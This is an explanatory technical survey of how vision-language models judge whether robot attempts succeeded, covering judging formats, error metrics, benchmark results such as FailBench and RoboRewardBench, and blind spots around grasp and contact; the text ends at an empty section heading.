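# Perceptual Blind Spots of Vision-Language Models That Judge Robot Behavior

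## What does a vision-language model do when it judges a robot?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Robotics researchers increasingly use VLMs instead of people to judge from a recording whether a robot carried out its instruction. A robot that learns by trial needs this judgment for every trial, and there can be many. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that one comparison of OpenVLA, a model that controls robot arms, with its rivals took more than 2,500 trials and over 100 hours of human labour.

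A VLM acts as a judge when it evaluates a robot's attempt, meaning one recorded try at one instructed task (papers also call this a rollout, episode or execution). The policy is the learned program that turns the robot's observations into movements. A judge has a blind spot when it repeatedly misreads one kind of visual evidence and so makes errors on the same kind of attempt.

### From the camera to the label

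*Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that practises with little human help. The robot is a Franka arm at a table with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug tree. Its instruction might be to put a cube into the bowl. A camera photographs the table from the same viewpoint before and after the robot's policy runs. The system sends both pictures and the instruction to a VLM, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which returns 1 for success or 0 for failure.

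The training algorithm then uses that digit as the reward, the quantity that training increases, and adjusts a small network that corrects the policy's movements. The digit also enters a log of the task's last 20 outcomes. The robot practises a task more often when its success rate in this log is lower. A task at 40% comes up three times as often as one at 80%, provided the scene allows both. A wrong 1 therefore rewards a failed movement and also reduces the practice that might have corrected it.

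One run got through 456 attempts in six hours this way, with no human reward labels. On separate test attempts scored by people, the success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%, averaged over five runs, so the judge was evidently good enough for this purpose. Fang and colleagues had compared five current models on 100 human-labeled before-and-after pairs, and the models judged 95% to 100% of them correctly. But these tasks require only coarse judgments, such as whether a cube is in the bowl or on the table, or whether a drawer is open or shut, and two photographs are usually enough to make them. A perfect score on 100 pairs is also consistent with a true error rate of about 3%.

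Other systems differ mainly in how much of the recording they give the judge. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models*, gave theirs only the instruction and the final frame. A final frame can show that a drawer is open, but the judge needs the "before" picture to tell whether it was open all along. Even with both pictures, the judge can't see what happened in between. The judge in *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) takes eight frames however long the attempt lasted, so for a thirty-second attempt it gets about one frame every four seconds. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, gave the full video to models that accepted video and 32 evenly spaced frames to those that didn't. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 now works from raw video instead of snapshots, which Hansen and Xu (2026),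 in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, present as a way to catch spills, slips and misalignments partway through.

If a robot's grasp slips in the time between two sampled frames, the model judging it can't see the slip. That error comes from the sampling rather than the model, but the resulting label looks the same either way. Anyone attributing an error to the model therefore has to check first which frames it received.

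The wording of the question also determines what a "yes" means. AutoEval's drawer judge answers "Is the drawer open? Answer yes or no", so a "yes" describes the scene. It doesn't mean the robot opened the drawer, as it would if the question were "Did the robot successfully open the drawer?" The question about the scene works in AutoEval because a second policy resets the scene between attempts. Without that reset, a robot that never moved could pass if an earlier attempt had left the drawer open.

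### Verdicts, grades and preferences

The yes-or-no form goes back to *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, in which Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) treated success detection as visual question answering, the task of answering a question about a picture. They cut recordings into clips of eight frames, one per second, paired each with a question of the form "Did the robot successfully…", and trained Flamingo, an early VLM, to reproduce human raters' answers. For a robot that inserted and removed gears, they counted an attempt as a success only if the model labelled the first clip a failure and the last a success.

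They used a VLM for its robustness. When they switched to a camera on the other side of the gear basket, the accuracy of purpose-built classifiers dropped by between 10 and 50 percentage points, and on some tasks it fell to chance. The Flamingo judge's accuracy dropped by less than 10 points. However, the model had to be trained on each domain first. Without that training, its accuracy in a simulated household was close to chance. Three years later, Fang and colleagues used an off-the-shelf model as their judge.

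A yes-or-no judgment doesn't show how far the robot got, so *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) asks for a grade from 1 to 5. A 1 means no change relevant to the goal, a 3 means good progress with major requirements unmet, a 4 means one minor requirement is unmet, and a 5 means everything is as instructed. In the paper's simulations, policies learned faster from a model that predicted these grades than from one that predicted only success or failure. But grades are harder to get right. Gemini Robotics ER 2 places a video frame in the correct fifth of the task's progress 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The rival models Hansen and Xu compared it with scored lower.

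The third form is a comparison. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, started from an older method in which people look at two pieces of robot behaviour and pick the better one, and they put a VLM in the person's place. The VLM receives two images from the robot's practice and a sentence stating the goal. It first writes a free-form comparison of the two. A second prompt feeds that text back and asks for a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, −1 if there is no discernible difference. The method discards the −1 pairs and fits a reward model to the rest. A reward model is a network whose score for an attempt, or here for a single image, becomes the quantity that training increases. The fit uses the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons:

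$$P(\text{image 2 beats image 1}) = \frac{e^{r(2)}}{e^{r(1)} + e^{r(2)}}$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score for an image, and training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the VLM's labels. The policy learns from the reward model rather than directly from the VLM, but the reward model's scores still reflect the VLM's mistakes.

On all seven simulated tasks that Wang and colleagues tried, this method of comparing images beat asking the VLM for a raw score between 0 and 1. In the drawer task, the network trained on raw scores predicted zero throughout, probably because so many of the scores were zero. But the closer two images were in true progress, the more often the comparison label was wrong or undecided. In three tasks with a simulated arm, the researchers made the robot transparent so that the VLM would focus on the object. This stopped the robot from blocking the view,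 but it also hid whether the gripper was holding something. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) later applied the same labelling to image pairs from an existing dataset, so that a robot could learn from old recordings.

Current models can combine all three forms of judgment. Given one recording, Robometer returns a success probability and a progress estimate at every frame. Given two, it also returns which one better fulfils the instruction. Navasardyan and colleagues point out that the richer forms still face the basic difficulty, because they all depend on the ability to tell whether the task succeeded.

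### What the label is for

When the label is used as a reward, it directly affects training. Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm this way, using their model to grade the end of each attempt instead of having a person mark the successes by hand.

A VLM used as a data filter determines which recordings a policy learns from. The 2024 system that judged final frames collected more than 30,000 attempts on five arms, and Zhou and colleagues retrained the policy only on the attempts the VLM had labelled successful.

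Policy evaluation combines the individual labels into a success rate. AutoEval, for example, runs about 500 attempts a day, with a judge fine-tuned on roughly 1,000 images of the scene. A robot can also use the label during a task to decide whether to retry a step or move on. Hansen and Xu describe this use for tasks such as tightening a light bulb or tying a trash bag.

Which errors matter most depends on what the judge is used for. A false positive is a failed attempt labelled a success, and a false negative is a successful attempt labelled a failure. When the judge filters training data, a false negative discards a good recording, while a false positive trains the policy on a failed one. A robot that uses the judge to decide whether to retry will leave a task unfinished after a false positive and repeat a finished task after a false negative. In evaluation, the two errors can cancel out,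 so the judge's success rate may be nearly right even if it mislabels many attempts. A close match between a system's overall success rates and human ones is therefore weak evidence that its judge labels individual attempts correctly. Du and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers should thoroughly characterise the effects of both errors before using such models as rewards.

### Counting the errors

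Plain accuracy, the share of all attempts that a judge labels correctly, can badly mislead when one outcome is much more common than the other. Navasardyan and colleagues tested RoboFAC-7B, a model trained specifically to analyse robot failures, on 30 failures and 30 successes from its own dataset as part of their larger benchmark. It labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures. At those rates, it would score high accuracy on a dataset made up mostly of failures.

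Balanced accuracy takes the share of failures judged correctly and the share of successes judged correctly, and averages the two:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{30}{30} + \frac{2}{30}\right) = 0.53$$

Guessing gives 0.50, so this judge is barely doing anything. Yet the developers had published an accuracy of 0.806. The discrepancy comes from their test set, which held 960 failures and 244 successes, so that about 80% of it was failures. The same two shares, weighted by that mix, give

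$$\frac{960}{1204}\cdot\frac{30}{30} + \frac{244}{1204}\cdot\frac{2}{30} = 0.81$$

which all but reproduces the published figure. A program that printed "failure" every time, without looking at anything, would have scored 0.80.

Balanced accuracy does not show the direction of a judge's errors. A judge that passed every attempt would score 0.50, as would one that failed every attempt, but the two would affect a robot's training very differently. Where they are available, the separate shares of successes and failures judged correctly are more informative than their average.

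Some judges return a score instead of a verdict, and someone has to choose a cut-off to turn the score into a verdict. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, and guessing gives 0.50 here too. When Robometer judged a robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured an AUROC of 0.850, which most people would take to mean that the judge is usable.

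### What counts as a blind spot

The AUROC of 0.850 covers all failures together. Luo and colleagues also measured it for wrong-object failures alone, in which the robot performs the instructed action on an object the instruction did not name. In this task, that meant opening the upper drawer. Robometer's AUROC for separating successes from these failures was 0.539, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. The overall AUROC is an average over the kinds of failure, weighted by how common each is, and only about a sixth of the failures were wrong-object failures. Robometer must therefore have scored about 0.91 on the rest, which were mostly attempts that made no progress.

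That pattern distinguishes a blind spot from random error. Random errors occur at about the same rate however the attempts are sorted, and asking the judge several times helps. A blind spot shows up only after sorting, and asking again mostly produces the same wrong answer.

The wrong drawer is a mistake about which object moved. Other kinds concern what happened to the right one, and the cases that Navasardyan and colleagues describe give a fair idea of them:

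- A missed grasp: a robot reaches for a bunch of grapes and its jaws never close. From one camera the grapes seem to be in the gripper; from two others they are plainly still on the table.
- A wrong spatial relation: a toy that belongs in a drawer ends up at the drawer's mouth.
- A hidden or missing object: an apple falls on the way to a bowl and appears in no later frame, and the judge reports it inside the bowl.
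- A near miss, which is a failed attempt whose final scene or motion closely resembles a success: a peg stops just short of full insertion.
- An object moved in a slightly wrong way: a robot carries a bolt to its hole and gives it only half the turn it needs.

The kinds overlap, and the toy at the drawer's mouth could pass for a near miss too.

A judge sometimes disagrees with a human label because the instruction is ambiguous, not because the judge has misperceived anything. "Put the cup next to the plate" does not specify a distance, so a judge that accepts 15 centimetres where the human rater wanted 10 has not misread the scene. In the simulated household that Du and colleagues used, human raters reached only about 88% balanced accuracy because they disagreed with one another. A judge that scores 88% there may have no perceptual problem left to fix. Benchmark builders usually exclude borderline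 attempts. FailBench, for example, leaves out those that its sources marked as suboptimal, as partial progress or as a 4 out of 5. This makes the labels cleaner, but it probably also removes some of the attempts on which judges would do worst.

A disagreement over a label can reveal a blind spot only if a fact about the attempt, such as whether the gripper closed or where the apple went, makes one label right and the other wrong. Two people can agree on everything in a recording, including that the robot poured the water without spilling, and still differ in taste over whether the slow pour was better than the quick one. Preference labels are especially open to differences of taste because they can rank two attempts that both succeeded.

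## How often do current models misjudge robot attempts?

The best judge on FailBench, a benchmark that Navasardyan and colleagues released in September 2026, gets roughly one attempt in four wrong. It misjudges about one attempt in ten from one of the benchmark's sources and four in ten from two others, so its average error rate is a poor guide to any particular robot.

### Thirteen judges on fourteen sources

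Navasardyan and colleagues screened about 30 public collections of robot recordings and kept 14, twelve of real robots and two of simulated ones. Each had to come with its own outcome labels and add a robot, a family of tasks or a type of failure that the set still lacked. They drew 2,197 attempts from these collections, 1,176 failures and 1,021 successes. A judge answers yes or no to whether each attempt succeeded.

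If researchers create failures with a fixed procedure, a judge can score well by recognising traces of that procedure. Three quarters of FailBench's attempts come from sources where the failures happened on their own, while a policy ran or a person steered the arm. In three other sources, people planned the failures in advance, and in another two, researchers created them after the recording, for example by reversing a successful movement. One source, from Robometer's developers, has no documented check of its labels, so Navasardyan and colleagues reviewed its clips by hand before sampling. Across the whole benchmark, they inspected about a quarter of the attempts and replaced any with a wrong or ambiguous label.

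The 13 judges are six general-purpose VLMs, two models trained for robot work and five trained specifically to detect failures. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest balanced accuracy, 0.77, averaged over the 13 sources that contain both outcomes. Gemma-4-31B, an open model also from Google, scored 0.75, and Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-4o both scored 0.69. The five failure-detection models scored between 0.50 and 0.63, below every general-purpose model except the smallest.

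The order of the top two depends on how the scores are averaged. When Navasardyan and colleagues pooled all the attempts instead of averaging over sources, Gemma led by 0.76 to 0.74. The panel of models was also somewhat dated by September 2026, since GPT-4o came out in 2024 and Gemini 3 Flash in 2025.

| Source | What the robot does | How the failures arose | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B | Mean of 13 judges |
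|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC | six real-robot tasks | planned | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| UR5-Fail | picks, places and pushes on a table | on their own | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| RoboReward | mixed tasks on many robots | made afterwards | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Robometer | mixed tasks at three universities | undocumented | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Robometer, simulated | household and tabletop tasks | on their own | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
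| SimplerEnv, simulated | tasks for a Google robot | on their own | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| RoboArena | mixed tasks in several laboratories | on their own | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| BotFails | kitchen-style tasks | planned | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| BridgeData V2-Fail | household tasks | made afterwards | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| PhAIL | moves items between bins | on their own | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| ArmnetBench | tabletop tasks with low-cost arms | on their own | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
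| RH20T | 15 kinds of manipulation skill | on their own | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| REASSEMBLE | assembles parts on a task board | on their own | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The fourteenth source, REFLECT, holds 30 kitchen failures and no successes. Gemini 3 Flash caught 12 of them and Gemma caught 22.

Some of this spread is noise. Most of the sources contribute 60 to 150 attempts, and with 100 attempts a balanced accuracy of 0.75 has a margin of error of about eight points either way. Navasardyan and colleagues ran both leading models a second time, as the baseline for another experiment, and Gemma's score on RoboArena went from 0.70 to 0.80. Both models' overall averages hardly changed (0.773 for Gemini and 0.768 for Gemma). PhAIL has only 13 successes, so misjudging one of them lowers a judge's balanced accuracy there by almost four points.

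The sources also define failure differently. BotFails counts an attempt as failed if annotators marked even one frame as anomalous. An attempt in which the robot fumbled and then recovered would therefore count as a failure, and a model that judged the attempt by its result and answered "success" would be marked wrong even though it had not misperceived anything.

In the two simulated sources, a program inside the simulator decides whether an attempt succeeded, and such programs make mistakes too. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the success checks of three other simulated benchmarks and found 61 defects across 49 tasks. One check counted a computer mouse as placed on its stand while the gripper still held it 21 centimetres above. Repairing the checks changed the verdict on up to 9.1% of a policy's attempts. That figure does not necessarily apply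 to the simulators in FailBench, but 600 of FailBench's attempts are labelled by this kind of program.

The overall result holds despite these caveats. Judges that score 0.95 on one source and 0.58 on another under the same protocol clearly have trouble with something specific, but the scores alone don't show what it is.

### Do the judges fail on the same attempts?

Navasardyan and colleagues measured how much the judges' errors overlapped, because errors shared by every judge might be the fault of the recordings. For each of the 78 pairs of judges, they divided the number of attempts that both got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. Identical errors would give 1 and entirely separate errors 0. The average was 0.28, which they read as a sign that the models differ in knowledge or perception.

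That sounds low, but even unrelated errors overlap sometimes. Two judges that each err on a quarter of the attempts, independently of one another, would score

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.25}{0.25 + 0.25 - 0.25 \times 0.25} = 0.14$$

Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma err at about that rate, and their overlap is 0.27, which means they share about 1.7 times as many errors as they would by chance.

The average over all pairs is harder to interpret, because it includes judges whose answers hardly depend on the recording, and their overlaps are weak evidence of what they perceive. RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B answer "failure" to nearly everything, so they misjudge nearly the same successes and their errors overlap at 0.82. Qwen3-VL-2B tends to answer "success", and its errors overlap with RoboFAC-7B's at 0.04.

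A majority vote among three judges is a more practical test, since it should correct many errors if the judges mostly make different ones. Navasardyan and colleagues tried this with their three strongest judges. The vote scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best judge alone, at about three times the cost. With the same error rates but unrelated errors, it would have scored about 0.82. All three judges were wrong on 134 attempts, compared with the little over 40 expected if their errors were unrelated.

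The three strongest judges share blind spots, but each also makes many errors of its own. Voting removes some of those. All three misjudged 134 attempts, and the eight other judges that don't answer "failure" by default all misjudged 59 of the same attempts. Some of those 59 may be mislabeled or impossible to settle from the available views. FailBench has no human scores on the same recordings that would distinguish these cases.

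### Object motion versus contact

Navasardyan and colleagues argue that judges are reliable when the outcome can be seen from which object moved, but close to chance when it depends on physical contact, such as whether the gripper's jaws closed on anything. This is their central claim, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the scores.

Judges did worse on the assembly recordings in REASSEMBLE than on any other source, and none exceeded 0.60 there. Assembly differs from the other sources in contact, but its parts are also small, and a judge may need to know the particular task board to tell a finished step from an unfinished one. Navasardyan and colleagues raise the small parts and the unfamiliar board as possible explanations for the low scores.

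The rest comes from Navasardyan and colleagues' reading of errors by hand, mostly Gemma's. They followed no fixed protocol, looked at a small share of the errors, and write that nothing in this part is statistically supported. The sources don't use the same categories of failure, and Navasardyan and colleagues did not label the 2,197 attempts by type, so there are no separate scores yet for contact failures and motion failures.

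Where a source does record its failure types, the scores match the claim only loosely. Ten of the 30 RoboFAC failures are grasping errors, which should be hard to judge, yet the two leading judges scored 0.90 and 0.95 on that source. All 50 failures from BridgeData V2-Fail involve the wrong object or the wrong placement or state of an object. Many of these should be easy to judge, but the same judges scored 0.79 and 0.71. Differences in how the failures were produced or recorded may explain both results. People planned the RoboFAC failures and may have made them conspicuous, while the BridgeData recordings contain only one frame from the start and one from the end. Luo and colleagues found that Robometer also missed which object moved, scoring near chance on the wrong drawer.

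The claim is still a reasonable hypothesis and matches many of the individual errors that Navasardyan and colleagues describe, but the difference between the two kinds of failure has not been measured.

### GPT-6 and Claude 5.5

More recent models do much better on at least one of these sources. Chen (2026) built an open judge called RoboJev-27B. *RoboJev* lists its scores, published in October 2026, next to those of several frontier models. One test set has 268 attempts from ArmnetBench, all on a low-cost arm called the SO-101. Another has 459 attempts from Robometer's held-out recordings, covering eight combinations of laboratory, robot and camera. The calculation for the table's last column is explained below.

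| Model (October 2026) | SO-101, balanced accuracy | Other laboratories, balanced accuracy | Other laboratories, AUROC | Balanced accuracy that this AUROC would allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% | 0.865 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% | 0.862 | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.5% | 74.4% | 0.869 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% | 0.861 | 78% |
| Robometer-4B | 67.7% | 59.8% | 0.818 | 74% |

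On ArmnetBench recordings, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma scored 0.71 and 0.78 in FailBench with video from three cameras, while the newer models scored 0.92 to 0.93 on Chen's set with only a few stills. The newer models are probably better, but the two tests did not use the same attempts. FailBench used only attempts by the most successful of seven policies, whereas Chen's set covers all seven, including weaker ones whose failures may be more obvious.

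Scores dropped by 14 to 18 points between the two test sets. An unfamiliar laboratory could explain the drop for RoboJev, because its training included SO-101 attempts and none from the other set. It doesn't explain the drop for GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models, since Chen gave them no special training on either set. They also did well on a third set of 135 videos that hobbyists and researchers had posted publicly, each from a different dataset. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol labelled 92.6% of these correctly, and Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 94.1%.

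So a new setting alone isn't enough to make these models misjudge attempts. The public videos were easier to judge, though, because Chen left out 65 of the 200 that one person had labelled, those whose outcome that person found unclear. The Robometer set may contain harder attempts, or less reliable labels, since no one documented a check of the labels. Gemini 3 Flash, an older model, reached 0.83 in FailBench on 120 manually reviewed Robometer recordings.

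### Why the AUROC stays near 0.86

The four frontier models have almost the same AUROC on the other laboratories, between 0.861 and 0.869, but their balanced accuracies differ by five points. Each model returned a probability of success, which Chen converted to a predicted success or failure using a fixed cut-off of 0.5. AUROC does not depend on the cut-off. An AUROC of 0.86 means that a model scores the failure above the success in about one success-failure pair in seven. The four models therefore rank attempts about equally well and differ mainly in where the cut-off falls among their scores.

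An AUROC of 0.86 also looks better than a balanced accuracy of 78%, but the two can describe the same performance. Suppose that the scores of successes and the scores of failures each follow a bell curve, with equal widths. The best possible cut-off then gives

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. For an AUROC of 0.862 this comes to 0.78. Real scores won't follow the curves exactly, which is how GPT-6.1 Sol can land slightly above its supposed limit. Still, the two GPT models seem to get about as much from their rankings as any cut-off could give them. The Claude models fall four or five points short, and Robometer-4B falls 14 short.

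A misplaced cut-off probably caused those shortfalls. Chen demonstrated the problem for RoboJev, whose probabilities were off by an average of 3 percentage points for the SO-101 and 15 for the other laboratories, where they were often too low. The Claude models may have the same problem, but this is an inference. If they do, a laboratory could recover a few points by labelling some of its own attempts and choosing a cut-off that suits them. Most of the remaining errors come from the ranking, which changing the cut-off can't fix.

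The frontier models received four frames from the main camera, taken at the start, one third of the way through, two thirds of the way through and at the end. In a thirty-second attempt, the frames are ten seconds apart. More frames might have raised the scores, but perhaps not by much. JEV-27B-VL, the model from which Chen trained RoboJev, scored 77.4% on data from the other laboratories with four frames and 79.4% with ten, though the wording of its prompt also changed. Using only the final frame made a much larger difference for RoboJev, lowering its AUROC from 0.890 to 0.776.

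### When the judge has to give a grade

The other large comparison, RoboRewardBench, is older and uses grades from 1 to 5 instead of yes-or-no judgments. Lee and colleagues published it in January 2026, after having 22 models grade 2,831 attempts by 14 types of robot. They scored each model by its mean absolute error, the average distance between its grade and the correct one, so lower is better. If all five grades were equally common, a program that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2.

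A thousand of the attempts come from RoboArena, where policies failed on their own and human evaluators scored their progress. The rest come from a large collection of successful demonstrations, which Lee and colleagues turned into failures. They kept some videos whole and changed the instruction. For instance, a recording of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failed attempt to clean the pot. They cut other videos off before the robot finished. A person then checked every example and discarded those with an unjustified grade.

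RoboReward 8B, which Lee and colleagues had trained on data of the same kind, had the lowest error, at 0.665. GPT-5 mini followed with 0.691, then GPT-5 with 0.811. Gemini 3 Pro came fifth (0.851) and GPT-5.2 sixth (0.887), just ahead of Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open model (0.892). Four models had errors above 1.2. No model did well on every set of recordings. Gemini 3 Pro's error, for example, was 0.28 on recordings of one robot setting tables and making coffee, but 1.79 on recordings of two arms handling a towel.

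GPT-5 mini's second place deserves some suspicion. Lee and colleagues used it to plan the altered instructions and screen the results, and the person doing the final check saw its reasoning, so examples it would grade differently were less likely to be included. On the RoboArena attempts, where people had assigned the scores, GPT-5 mini still beat GPT-5 (0.862 to 1.028) but did slightly worse than Qwen3-VL 8B.

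The RoboRewardBench ranking doesn't carry over to FailBench either. Gemini 3 Flash, first on FailBench, is twelfth on RoboRewardBench with 0.917, and RoboReward 8B, first on RoboRewardBench, scored only 0.62 on FailBench. The rankings differ because the tests measure different skills. A judge that can tell success from failure but gives every failure a 1 would do well on FailBench and badly on RoboRewardBench, where many failures deserve a 2 or a 3.

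Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 came eleventh in January, with an error of 0.906, and Google has updated the model twice since. Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, reported in April that the next version detected success more often than both its predecessor and Gemini 3 Flash. In July, Hansen and Xu reported that Gemini Robotics ER 2 had the highest accuracy of the models they compared, on both images and video. It also identified the moment of a critical event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. Google ran these tests on examples it selected itself, so the scores can't be compared with those from FailBench or RoboRewardBench.

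The most recent comparison, from November 2026, comes closer to sorting errors by what the judge got wrong. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 1,117 videos of real robots and labelled which of the task's conditions held at each moment. They used the labels to build separate tests for four situations: the robot moves without the intended effect, the robot breaks a requirement such as the destination, the robot achieves something and then loses it, or the decisive view is missing. Of 27 judges and reward models, the strongest ranked whole attempts well enough to choose between them or filter data. Moment-by-moment scores were less trustworthy because they followed how much of the attempt had elapsed more closely than the state of the task. RoboReward's model was good at filtering finished attempts but the worst at noticing when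 a robot had undone its own progress.

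## Can they tell whether the robot touched, held or released the object?

To move an object, a robot has to touch it, hold it and let go of it in the right place. Some judges must report these steps directly. One prompt in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, gives the model one picture of the target object and eight images of the attempt. The model must decide whether the gripper touched nothing, touched the wrong object, touched the right one without closing around it, or grasped it. Most judges only have to report whether the task succeeded, but they still need to judge contact correctly whenever success depends on it.

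Navasardyan and colleagues claim that judges perform close to chance in such cases. The best evidence for this comes from recordings of assembly work, but some newer results count against the claim.

### What a grasp looks like on camera

Take, as an illustration, a camera whose picture is 640 pixels wide and shows 60 centimetres of table. If a gripper stops 2 millimetres short of an object, the gap in the picture is

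$$2\ \text{mm} \times \frac{640\ \text{pixels}}{600\ \text{mm}} \approx 2\ \text{pixels}$$

wide, and a shadow or video compression can easily erase it. A sharper camera helps only if the extra pixels reach the model. In the open judge RoboJev, for example, Chen resizes each frame to about 288 pixels on its short side, so a 1024-by-576 recording loses half its width and height.

The fingers also hide the surfaces they press on, and a gripper that seems to hold an object when seen from one side may be empty when seen from another. A judge therefore often has to infer contact from what happens next, such as whether the object rises with the gripper. This doesn't work when the contact is the last thing that happens, as when a robot presses a button or pushes a plug into its socket.

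Force is even less visible to a camera. In *REASSEMBLE*, Sliwowski, Jadav and colleagues (2025) put a force sensor on a robot's wrist while it assembled small parts. As the robot inserted a waterproof connector, the force dipped briefly when the plug lined up with its socket, and the gripper then kept pressing until the connector snapped into place. When the robot put down a peg, the force fell almost to zero as the gripper opened. The sensor recorded these changes clearly, but a camera records only any small movements that accompany them. Sliwowski and colleagues argue that cameras alone can't reliably capture the contact information that assembly requires.

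### The assembly recordings

For the REASSEMBLE dataset, people steered a Franka arm with a device that let them feel the forces on the gripper. The robot picked up, inserted, removed and put down 17 parts, including gears, pegs and electrical plugs, on a task board designed by NIST, the US standards institute. Of the 4,551 recorded actions, 516 failed. In most failed picks, the gripper missed the part or the part slipped out as the jaws closed. Removals often failed because a misaligned gripper jammed the part in its socket. Insertions failed the most, and one of the worst parts was a BNC connector. The robot has to line it up with its socket and then twist it until it locks.

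FailBench includes 124 of these actions, 64 failures and 60 successes. The failures are divided equally among eight types, named after the steps of an action: approach, grasp, lift, align, push, twist, pull and release. Each judge received video from two fixed cameras and one on the robot's wrist.

In the main evaluation, eleven of the thirteen judges scored between 0.49 and 0.54, and none exceeded 0.60. With so few attempts, each score has a margin of error of about nine points. The eleven weaker judges may have performed no better than chance, and even 0.60 is only just above it.

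That 0.60 isn't a firm limit, though. Navasardyan and colleagues used the second run of the two leading judges as the baseline for an experiment in cropping the images to the part that mattered. Gemini 3 Flash first used four frames and the instruction to draw a box around the region that would show the outcome. The judge then received only that region from the fixed cameras.

| What the judge received | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B |
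|---|---|---|
| Full frames, main evaluation | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Full frames, second run | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Only the region inside the box | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| The region inside the box, enlarged | not tested | 0.62 |
| Full frames, blacked out outside the box | not tested | 0.65 |

Even 0.65 is a poor score, and the differences in the table could all be noise. Cropping corrected 12 of Gemini's errors on these recordings and introduced 9 new ones. If a cluttered picture were the main problem, removing the clutter should have helped more. The experiment doesn't show whether a sharper picture would help, because enlarging a crop adds no detail that the camera missed.

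The small parts and the unfamiliar board could still explain the low scores. Someone who has never used the board can't be sure how far each peg should go in, or how a locked connector differs from an unlocked one.

Another experiment by Sliwowski and colleagues gives both explanations some support. They tested DiffAct, a model that divides a video into named actions, on the same dataset. It labelled 61.5% of the frames correctly, compared with 88.9% on a dataset of people making salads, and it confused a round peg with two square ones. Some of that gap is probably because DiffAct had 69 actions to choose from for the board and only 19 for the salads, but the parts are evidently hard to tell apart even for a model trained on them.

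Most of these outcomes probably left some visible trace. Sliwowski and colleagues checked the success labels against the videos by hand and corrected any that didn't match. The check was not blind, because the operators had felt the forces and the checkers already had a label. Still, if people who know the board can usually confirm the outcome on video, judges that score 0.50 are missing evidence that the recordings contain.

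The score also covers more than contact. It includes approaches, for instance, in which the part moves through free space until it reaches its socket. There were only eight failures of each type, too few to compare the types.

### A drawer and a toy monkey

Lee and colleagues examined three attempts that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robot work, had graded wrongly on their 1-to-5 scale. They then asked the model in a separate prompt to describe each video in detail.

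In the first attempt, the robot was supposed to pull out a drawer in a small wooden box. The gripper missed the handle and dropped to its right, and the drawer stayed shut. The model gave the attempt a 5. It described the scene accurately, down to the words "Green Beans" on a can in the background, but it also reported that the fingers closed around the handle and that the arm then dragged the box along. The video shows no clear sign of either. Even if both had happened, the attempt would have failed, because dragging the whole box doesn't open the drawer.

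In the second attempt, the robot did open the drawer, and the model gave it a 2. The model's description ended with the gripper in front of the handle, apparently about to grasp it. The description identified this as the final frame, three seconds into the video. The drawer may have opened after the last frame that the model processed.

The third instruction was to move a toy monkey onto a yellow towel. In the last frame, the monkey is above the towel and seems to be still in the gripper. The model also gave this attempt a 5 and described the gripper as lowering the toy onto the towel. Lee and colleagues call the toy "obviously hovering" in one place and the final frame ambiguous in another, so this may have been a hard case rather than a plain mistake.

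Only the monkey attempt tests whether the model can see contact. In both drawer attempts, a judge could have ignored the gripper and checked whether the drawer was open or shut. Going by Navasardyan and colleagues' account, this should have made them easy to judge. Lee and colleagues suggest that in the first attempt the model recognised a familiar action and filled in its usual ending. The model's description fits this explanation, but the model wrote it after giving the grade, and it may not reflect how the model arrived at a 5. Lee and colleagues picked the three attempts because the grades were wrong, so these attempts don't show how often such errors occur.

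Hand-picked examples can easily mislead readers about a model. *RoboFAC* (2025) shows failures that its own model, RoboFAC-7B, diagnosed correctly and GPT-4o did not. But on the 60 attempts that FailBench takes from that paper's dataset, GPT-4o scored 0.85 and RoboFAC-7B scored 0.53.

### Contact failures that judges do catch

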